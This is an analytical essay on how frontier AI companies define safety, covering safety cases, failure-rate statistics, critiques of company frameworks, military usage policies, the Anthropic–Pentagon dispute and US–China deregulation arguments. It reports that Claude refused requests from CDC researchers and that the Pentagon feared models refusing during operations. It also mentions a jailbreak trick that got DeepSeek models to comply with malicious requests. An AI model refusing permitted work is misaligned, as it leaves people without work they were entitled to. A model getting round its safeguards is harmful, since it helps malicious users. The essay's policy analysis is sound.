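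Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, reach a similar conclusion in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), but with more sympathy for the people they criticise. They think most safety cases for frontier AI examine a finished model and conclude that it is safe because testers found nothing bad. Aircraft makers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced the danger throughout its design. For AI, the equivalent evidence would include what a company removed from the training data and how it will monitor the model after release.

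Feakins and colleagues still think the method can work for AI. They sketch a safety case whose main claim is that a model will not lead to a catastrophe, and they support it with evidence from development, release and later monitoring. So the engineers' method is compatible with the companies' focus on catastrophe. If companies adopted OpenAI's proposal for safety documents during training, it would answer part of the York criticism.

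### What it takes to prove a failure rate

Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate what they mean by a threshold with Safety Integrity Levels, a scale engineers use for safety equipment. Each level limits how often the equipment may fail when someone needs it. The first two columns below come from their paper, and the third gives the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the equipment meets the level.

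| Safety Integrity Level | Chance of failure on each demand | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

For example, a valve that must close when the pressure in a pipe rises too far must fail less than once in 1,000 demands to reach level 3. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, its chance of working would be 0.999 each time and 0.999ⁿ for *n* times in a row. For 1,000 trials this comes to 37 per cent, so a valve that is not good enough would often pass. For 3,000 trials it falls to just under 5 per cent. An engineer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the valve failed once, she would need about 4,700 trials in all to make the same claim.

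The calculation works only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the valve will operate. It is hard to see how a company could meet these requirements when claiming that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Nobody has defined what counts as one trial. A thousand versions of the same trick question are not independent trials, and real attackers change their methods when one fails. Each new version of the model would also need its own trials.

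Even a proven failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be too high. If 10,000 people a year tried to get past a model's safeguards against weapons requests, about ten would succeed.

Companies test for an ability that a catastrophe would require, such as guiding a novice through producing a pathogen, rather than trying to count catastrophes. They reason that a model without the ability cannot cause harm by that route. This is sensible, but it doesn't show how likely it is that the test missed something.

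Feakins and colleagues doubt that many of the numerical methods used in older industries will transfer to frontier AI, because the models are so complex and uncertain. They would welcome an AI equivalent of Safety Integrity Levels, but note that engineers have long had reservations about the original levels. For now, numerical targets suit narrower claims, such as how often a filter blocks a defined set of requests.

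### Why the critics fear for military systems

Several frontier companies now sell to armed forces, and Khlaaf and Myers West think loose terms are most dangerous in military use. Military standards make officials responsible for accepting the risk of a new system. An official who reads that a model has a "safety case" may assume it meets those standards and approve a system that only appears to comply.

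Defence engineers normally check that a system meets its specification and that it serves its purpose under realistic conditions. The two critics say the US Defense Department's Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI, instead evaluated general capabilities. They say its work led to a unit for rapid experiments, and that few details of that unit's testing methods have been published. A high score on puzzles does not show that a model can translate an intercepted Arabic phone call. The critics cite reporting that Israeli forces used commercial models to transcribe and translate such calls in Gaza, despite evidence that these models perform poorly in Arabic.

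Mistakes also build up when one AI system passes its output to another. If translation, identification and damage assessment were each right 90 per cent of the time and erred independently, all three would be right only 73 per cent of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that armies will come to accept such performance and that civilian standards, which borrow from military ones, will then fall too.

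Jane Rathbun, then the US Navy's chief information officer, shared some of this concern and warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". Khlaaf and Myers West plausibly explain how a misleading term could lead an official to approve a system, but their account remains a prediction because they do not identify an official who did so.

### Rigorous enough for promises, too immature for laws

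In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) focus less on whether a safety technique works than on how else it benefits the company that uses it. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that programmers can use code to reduce the burden of obeying the law. His main example was file-sharing networks, which were designed to get around copyright enforcement. Wu called this avoidance and contrasted it with changing the law, which companies mainly did by lobbying. Yew and Judge think technology can help companies change the law as well as avoid it.

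They cite a 2018 deal in which Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops as an example of avoidance. Neither company saw the other's raw customer records, so customers gained some privacy. But privacy laws mostly apply to data that identify people, and a company can argue that encrypted data do not. Google could learn more about shoppers while claiming that stricter rules did not apply. In 2021 Google also told the European Union that some privacy-protecting techniques would make it hard to give regulators the dataset access that the draft AI Act required.

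The change that most concerns frontier companies involves their safety tests. A company's promise to add safeguards when a model reaches a threshold reassures people only if its tests are reliable, so OpenAI calls its tests "science-backed", and Anthropic says its tests provide "strong evidence" of what a model can do.

When governments consider making such tests compulsory, however, the companies have called the same science "nascent". OpenAI did so in a 2023 response to an official request for comment, and Anthropic in a letter about California's SB 1047 bill. The natural way to improve an immature science is to do more research, and the companies fund some of it. That research makes the voluntary tests more credible, and the companies can again argue that voluntary promises are enough.

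Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques fail. Encryption can protect privacy, and a safety test can find a real danger. The same work can also help a company resist a law.

The companies' two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can rewrite its framework in weeks, whereas a legislature may leave a bad test in force for years. Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests suggests that the science really was immature. But a test too uncertain to write into law is also a weak reason to release a model. Anthropic partly accepted this in May 2025, when it applied its stricter safeguards before establishing that its new model needed them.

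OpenAI has since called for mandatory national regulation with common testing requirements, which counts against the view that the argument about immature science was only an excuse. If it were, the companies would keep making it however much the tests improved. It is also hard to prove that the companies' arguments changed any law. For example, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts much of it, but Yew and Judge do not show that Google's request was the reason.

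### Harms outside the frameworks

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, found gaps even in the treatment of very large harms. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, counted a catastrophe only if it was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". This could leave out an attack that combines several models, each of which had passed its own tests, or a harm to which AI contributes indirectly, such as a stream of false stories that slowly destroys trust in elections. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but most thresholds still apply to one company's model at a time.

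Kasirzadeh also thought companies could be tempted to choose thresholds that favor them. A company that sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 100,000 deaths rather than 10,000 will classify fewer of its models as dangerous, and neither figure has an obvious justification.

Other critics want companies to count harms that are not catastrophes. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that the field neglects lost jobs, inequality and the unpaid use of creators' work. They cite research in which online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent after ChatGPT appeared. They want support for displaced workers and royalties for people whose work goes into training data. These are serious proposals, but they mostly concern who gains and who loses from AI that works as intended, and "safety" may not be the best word for that.

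Dependence on AI fits the word "safety" more easily. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) worry that people who rely heavily on chatbots may lose skills or become addicted. They searched the technical documents of seven model families, including OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's, for keywords about different harms. Discrimination and hate speech had appeared in the documents from the start, but dependence and loss of skill hardly appeared. They found a similar gap in academic research, where only ten of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to thinking and mental health.

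A keyword search shows what people mention, not how much work they do on it. Still, the result shows that frontier companies pay attention to discrimination, contrary to a common complaint. But discrimination does not trigger the thresholds that can stop a model's release.

Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, thinks the emerging idea of AI safety may suit large companies because, if "safe" covers only visible failures, they could sell a system as safe even if it discriminates in ways people can't see. For example, an AI system might reject a woman's job application for reasons linked to her sex. She would have to show that this happened, but she could not do so if the system gave no reasons. Deepak P. also suggests that the idea had begun to shift the EU's AI Act away from people's rights. However, his evidence is a change of wording in a press release, and the final Act does regulate AI used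 in hiring.

### Too weak on catastrophe itself

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the opposite criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews five companies' frameworks as they stood in early 2025. They are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but they do not speak for MIRI as a whole.

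Critics compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines she can detect, improves her detector, and allows for the mines it will miss. The frameworks do best at avoiding known dangers and barely address those nobody has thought of. Anthropic, for instance, promised to make a compelling case that it had examined every substantial threat. In the same policy, it left very persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough.

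Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate the total risk it creates, including the chance that it fails to foresee a dangerous ability, the chance that its tests miss one, and the chance that its safeguards fail. If each of these failures had a 5 per cent chance of occurring and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 14 per cent. None of the frameworks included a process for producing such figures or an acceptable level of risk after all the safeguards were in place. A test result shows the least a model can do, since someone may later find a better way to draw out its abilities, but the frameworks treated it as the most the model could do.

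Collman and colleagues believe the companies have a strong incentive to avoid estimating the probability of disaster, because an honest estimate would frighten investors and lawmakers. This prediction depends on their view that disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence. A company could reply that invented probabilities would make guesses look like science. Collman and colleagues answer that a published guess at least gives outsiders something to criticise, and that NASA publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure.

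Some of the frameworks have changed since the review. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version the review examined. Anthropic now has to say whether it believes its models' benefits justify their risks, which is part of what the review called for.

MIRI's writers, like Khlaaf and Myers West, want a stated limit on risk and evidence that a company has stayed within it, and they object to the company choosing that limit by itself. The two groups would disagree about almost everything else, since Khlaaf and Myers West regard talk of existential risk as a pretext for lowering standards.

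### The case for a narrow definition

Some of the best-known defenders of a narrow definition are also outside the companies. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, spoke to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, who thinks that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different problems and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with extinction, also asked people to be more precise about what worries them. Both men lead efforts that would lose attention if "AI safety" came to cover many more problems.

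A narrow definition can make promises easier to test. Outsiders can check whether a company ran its weapons tests and added the safeguards it promised, but they could hardly check a promise to be good for society. This is a good reason to leave out lost jobs, which depend on millions of decisions by employers, but a weak reason to leave out discrimination, since researchers already have datasets and tests for it. Claims about catastrophe can also be very hard to test, as the failure-rate example shows.

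Albergotti adds that different bodies should handle different harms. The US agency for workplace safety does not police discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs. Other laws already cover much of what the frameworks omit. For example, an employer who unlawfully rejects women cannot avoid liability by blaming the software. But such laws help only if victims can discover what happened, which is the difficulty Deepak P. described, and hardly any laws stop employers from replacing workers with AI.

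A broad definition may also draw safety into partisan politics. Someone who attended a 2024 discussion by a White House advisory committee told Albergotti about a worry that conservatives would come to see AI safety as "woke AI". Preventing bioweapons has support in both parties, but might lose it if the same officials also judged whether an image generator's output was diverse enough.

The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed with this account. She said that early work on safe algorithms had always covered a wide range of harms, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow that range. She also pointed out that both parties care about harms such as fraud against older people. Later events do not suggest that a narrow definition avoids political conflict. In February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance dismissed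 "hand-wringing about safety" altogether, and that month Britain renamed its comparatively narrow institute the AI Security Institute.

### Whether the omissions serve the companies

If self-interest explains the frameworks, we would expect companies to leave out the harms that would cost them the most to include and cover those that would cost them little. The table shows how the five frontier companies compared in the previous section handle the main harms in this dispute.

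| Harm | Does it trigger a threshold? | Cost to the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of creators' work without payment | No | Lawsuits and settlements now; licence fees if creators win |
| Lost jobs | No | Little legal risk now; limits on automation would reduce sales |
| Dependence and loss of skill | No | Some lawsuits now; less use would mean less revenue |
| Discrimination | No | Legal risk now, much of it for the firms that use the model |
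| Harm from many systems together | No | Little now, because it is hard to assign blame |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes, at all five | Safeguards, security and possible delay |
| Cyberattack | Yes, except at Anthropic | Safeguards and delay, as with OpenAI's Astra |
| Automated AI research | At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Possible delay to their most valuable work |

Several omissions fit the self-interest explanation. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. The same year, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. If a company's framework treated emotional dependence or the unpaid use of books as a reason to hold back a model, such claimants could use it as evidence. Chalkidis and Søgaard also point out that technology companies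 have no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

But the harms covered by the frameworks can also restrict the companies' own work. OpenAI paused training and held up research on Astra because of its cyber abilities, and a threshold for automated research could delay the work on which Anthropic's business plan may depend. A company looking only for easy promises would have chosen others. Unlike in a lawsuit, though, the company itself decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, and it can rewrite the policy if the restrictions become too burdensome. Announcing a dangerous new ability also advertises how powerful the company's product is.

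Discrimination fits poorly with the simplest version of the charge, because it carries legal risk and yet the companies have paid attention to it for years, although outside their thresholds. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that the law and customers' wish for comfortable products partly explain this attention, though they admit that their list of causes relies heavily on their own perception. If they are right, legal risk makes a company pay attention to a harm, and companies would be most likely to neglect profitable harms that no law forbids, such as much everyday dependence on chatbots.

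Dependence is also neglected partly because it is harder to test for. Its effects develop over many conversations, whereas a tester can recognise a hateful sentence at once. Chalkidis and Søgaard also found little research on dependence at a conference devoted to fairness and accountability. They partly blame industry influence over academic research, but that explanation is less convincing for a conference where many scholars are critical of the industry.

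OpenAI and Google DeepMind face similar pressures, but in 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its thresholds and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own, so commercial interest did not force either choice. Cohere and Nvidia put discrimination in their frameworks, which suggests that the frontier companies could too. The omissions help the companies, but the evidence does not show that the companies made them for that reason.

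How much the omissions help the companies depends on what lawmakers do with the definition. If existing discrimination, copyright and product liability laws still apply alongside a safety law based on catastrophe, a company gains little from leaving those harms out of its framework. It would gain far more from a federal law that adopted the narrow definition and stopped states from regulating the harms left out.

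## How does national-security work affect what companies call safe?

National-security work has led frontier companies to permit military uses of AI that their own rules once excluded. It has also given them an argument against regulation, because any rule that slows American companies may help China.

Most of the changes appear in usage policies, the contract terms governing how customers may use a model. Safety frameworks cover a model's capabilities, so a company can sell a model to an army without crossing any threshold in its framework.

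### How the companies opened their models to armed forces

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy listed "military and warfare" among the activities it banned because of a high risk of physical harm. OpenAI then replaced the list with a general rule against using its products to harm people, which still forbade developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. The company said it wanted clearer rules and that some national-security projects fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Read literally, the new wording allowed much more, such as an air force using ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries for its bombers. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was working with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on defences against drones.

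Anthropic kept its general policy and made exceptions to it. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development as another permitted use.

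Under such exceptions, Anthropic permits one customer to do what it forbids another. That can be reasonable, since an intelligence agency, unlike a criminal gang, answers to laws and oversight committees. But what a company calls safe then depends partly on which governments it trusts, and Anthropic was judging agencies that were also its customers.

Google made the firmest promise in 2018, when it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Thousands of its employees had protested against its work on a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google deleted the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained that democracies should lead the global competition in AI. Google's new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law. Outsiders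 could check the old pledge against what Google sold, but Google decides what oversight is appropriate. Meta had made a similar change in November 2024, when it let US defence and intelligence agencies use its Llama models despite its own policy's ban on military use.

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced agreements with the same maximum value for Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it could bring in at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic earns that much in about half a day at the pace of its latest reported quarter. The contracts therefore do little to explain the policy changes, most of which came earlier, although the companies may have hoped for larger military sales later.

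### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

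Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, a US agency can buy people's location records from a data broker, but its analysts have no time to read millions of them. An AI model could read them all and build a profile of each person.

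Amodei's claim on weapons was about whether a model was fit for a stated use, and Khlaaf and Myers West find that military purchasing lacks this kind of evidence. But the claim relied on Anthropic's own training and testing. His claim on surveillance was mainly a view of what the law should forbid.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But an "any lawful use" clause also permits uses that become lawful later. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The Pentagon wanted that freedom because it thought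 elected leaders and their appointees should not need a supplier's permission to change military policy.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, even though the second implied that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

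Hours later, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its published terms allowed all lawful purposes. They barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and after criticism OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own cloud service and keep control of their safety filters. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei told his staff that these protections were "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his customer, but the criticism had some merit, because the published limit on weapons added nothing to the law and policy that he considered inadequate.

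OpenAI later described its limits more firmly. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which the company said its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. Outsiders would need the full contracts to confirm this, but if it is true, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused to accept from Anthropic.

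### The government's case and the two rulings

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

The government argued that elected leaders answer for what the armed forces do, so a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the technical reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and hard to inspect, and that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a war. He also accused the company of wanting a say in operational decisions. He later said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December that officials would have to call and ask for an exception to one of the two bans, which an officer under attack might not have time to do.

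Two incidents added to these fears. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Based on press reports in the court record, RedState identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Claude had also refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

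Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he thinks commanders face too much uncertainty if a supplier they depend on reserves the right to restrict lawful uses of its product.

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and one of the two designations, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found little support for Michael's fears. Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude, and it cannot change or switch off a model that the Pentagon has installed. The government no longer claimed otherwise, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings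 people cannot inspect. The CDC had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to how it used Claude in the disputed operation.

The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

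The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had been more receptive to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation because it did not want judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

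The outcomes differ partly because the courts applied different laws. Lin's case depended on the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, even if the motive is noble. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to supply updates. That answers part of Lin's reasoning, because the Pentagon's tests of one version cannot show how the next will behave.

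The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. Every frontier company trains its models to refuse some requests, so Katsas's reading of the law could make any of them a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon wanted work that its models refuse to do.

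The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted, although they had much the same record. The appeals court found that the designation was prompted by Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not by its advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. There is evidence for both views. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract, but in his announcement he attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press among the reasons for the designation.

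On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

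For now, Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Other agencies can still buy from Anthropic. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved US public-sector security teams could now use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, on a government cloud service.

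Michael still defends the designation. He told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that only two restrictions remained in dispute by the end of the negotiations.

### Who should set the limits

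Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms after Hegseth had told it what the penalty would be. It told Lin's court that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and that more than a hundred worried business customers had contacted it. Anthropic had reason to estimate its losses generously because it was suing over them, but at least one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract did switch to a rival's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration. The episode is good evidence that a frontier company will sometimes restrict a powerful customer at a cost to itself.

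The refusal may also have helped Anthropic commercially. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Amodei could not have counted on either when he refused.

Anthropic does not hold all its limits as firmly as those it defended against Hegseth. Its new safety policy, which dropped the old pledge to pause, took effect on 24 February, the day of his ultimatum. The limits it defended were also narrow. They protected only Americans from mass surveillance, and Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough. A model can help attack a foreign computer network and still meet Anthropic's standard of safe military use.

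Critics have a serious argument that legislators should set these limits. Voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him, and a company that is free to refuse to support surveillance could later refuse to help enforce a law that most voters want. OpenAI partly agrees. In its July statement, it described companies' role as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it backs legislation on the riskiest military uses.

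However, suppliers routinely decide what to sell and on what terms, and the Pentagon had other companies to buy from. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word. Without a clear law, either the company or the department that wanted to use its product would in practice set the limits.

The two bans also raise different questions. One is how often Claude makes mistakes. Anthropic knows more about this than the Pentagon does, and a commander would be unwise to ignore what it says. The other is how closely a government may watch its own citizens, a political question on which Anthropic has no special authority. If Congress restricted mass surveillance with AI, the restriction would apply under "any lawful use" terms, and each supplier's views would matter less.

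The dispute may affect the advice that companies give governments. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the punishment threatened to discourage open debate about dangerous uses of AI. The government's attempt to cut off a supplier that publicly disagreed with it gives companies that want federal contracts another reason not to voice doubts about military AI.

### China as a reason for almost anything

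In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, a national strategy published that July. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy decisions would settle (both quoted in Abiri, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). The companies drew different conclusions from this rivalry. The table lists some of their main requests in March 2025.

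| Request | Company | Security reason | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Chinese developers will use the material anyway | AI developers, at the expense of authors |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Anthropic | China would have less computing power | US AI developers; chipmakers lose sales |
| Export rules that burden cloud companies less | Google | US technology would stay competitive abroad | Google and other cloud providers |
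| Government tests of models for security risks | Anthropic | Officials would learn early about dangerous abilities | The public, and companies that already run such tests |
| More electricity for data centres | All three | The US could build the computing power it needs | All large US developers |

OpenAI and Google also wanted federal rules to override state AI laws.

The security argument was weakest for copyright. OpenAI said that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use data freely and American ones could not. A ban on training with copyrighted work could hold American developers back, but paying for the work would mainly increase their costs, and most of them can raise money easily. Anthropic kept growing after it settled with authors over pirated books, although the judge in that case had found the training itself lawful.

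Export controls are more clearly connected to security. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, so the US government can limit how many China gets. Anthropic wanted the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. To make smuggling harder, Anthropic also wanted to lower the number of chips that buyers in a middle tier of countries could import without a licence.

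Controls on chip exports to China slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. A company that sincerely feared Chinese military AI would also ask for these controls, so Anthropic's motive can't be inferred from its request alone. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has argued for them even when doing so was awkward for him. In January 2026, two months after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia opposed the controls and had billions of dollars of sales to protect.

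### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks governments have accepted a bad bargain by giving up safety rules to stay ahead of a rival. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it is a bad bargain even for someone who cares only about national security.

Abiri says the bargain makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down considerably, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. The gap in performance between US and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Research on environmental rules suggests that they generally do little damage to competitiveness and can encourage innovation. He also thinks that deregulation exposes a country to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to biological weapons within a few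 years, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. He takes this division into periods from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the Senate.

Whether dropping a testing rule extends America's lead over China depends on how Chinese developers catch up. Suppose that dropping the rule lets an American company release each model three months earlier, and that Chinese developers can copy any model six months after its release. They will then catch up three months earlier too, so the American lead stays at six months, while dangerous abilities spread sooner and with less testing. But if Chinese developers progress at their own pace, for instance because they lack chips, the earlier release adds three months to the lead.

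The best reply to Abiri is that even a short lead can be valuable, because defenders who find flaws before a rival has a comparable model can fix them first. From April to July 2026, some of the organisations in Anthropic's trial of its cybersecurity model reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws, according to unwire.hk. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not said how serious they were or how many have been fixed, so the benefit may be smaller than the count implies.

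A short lead could also grow. If AI tripled the speed of the leading country's AI research while its rival's speed stayed the same, the lead would grow by two months every month. Abiri's figures for the performance gap cannot rule this out, because they end in early 2025, before AI did much of the work at these companies. His evidence from environmental rules is also indirect. A law that makes a company publish a safety report costs it little, but a law that makes it wait six months before each release could cost it a great deal.

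Still, this reply is a better argument for developing models quickly than for dropping safeguards. The defenders in Anthropic's trial had time to look for flaws because the company did not release the model to everyone at once. If the US had the most powerful models but guarded them badly, a rival could steal them and the lead would disappear.

Abiri's title suggests a trap in which each country deregulates because the other does. But there is no trap if he is right that rules do little to hold a country back and that leads soon disappear, because a country would then be better off regulating alone. Otherwise, neither country can safely slow down first, and they need an agreement. His account of the companies is also too simple, because OpenAI and Google cited competition with China to argue for fewer restrictions on their own work, while Anthropic cited it to ask for government testing of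 models, including its own.

### From safety institutes to security and standards

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in late 2023 to test advanced models. Both governments renamed theirs in 2025.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child abuse. Much of this work was already under way. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services, so the government was becoming a partner of a company whose models its institute tested.

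The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with companies. The government also told it to resist other countries' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and to assess foreign AI systems. It therefore has to both look for dangers in American models and defend the companies that make them against foreign regulators.

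In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get round the models' refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, and good publicity for DeepSeek's American competitors. The centre would be more convincing as a neutral tester if it published equally critical comparisons of American companies' models.

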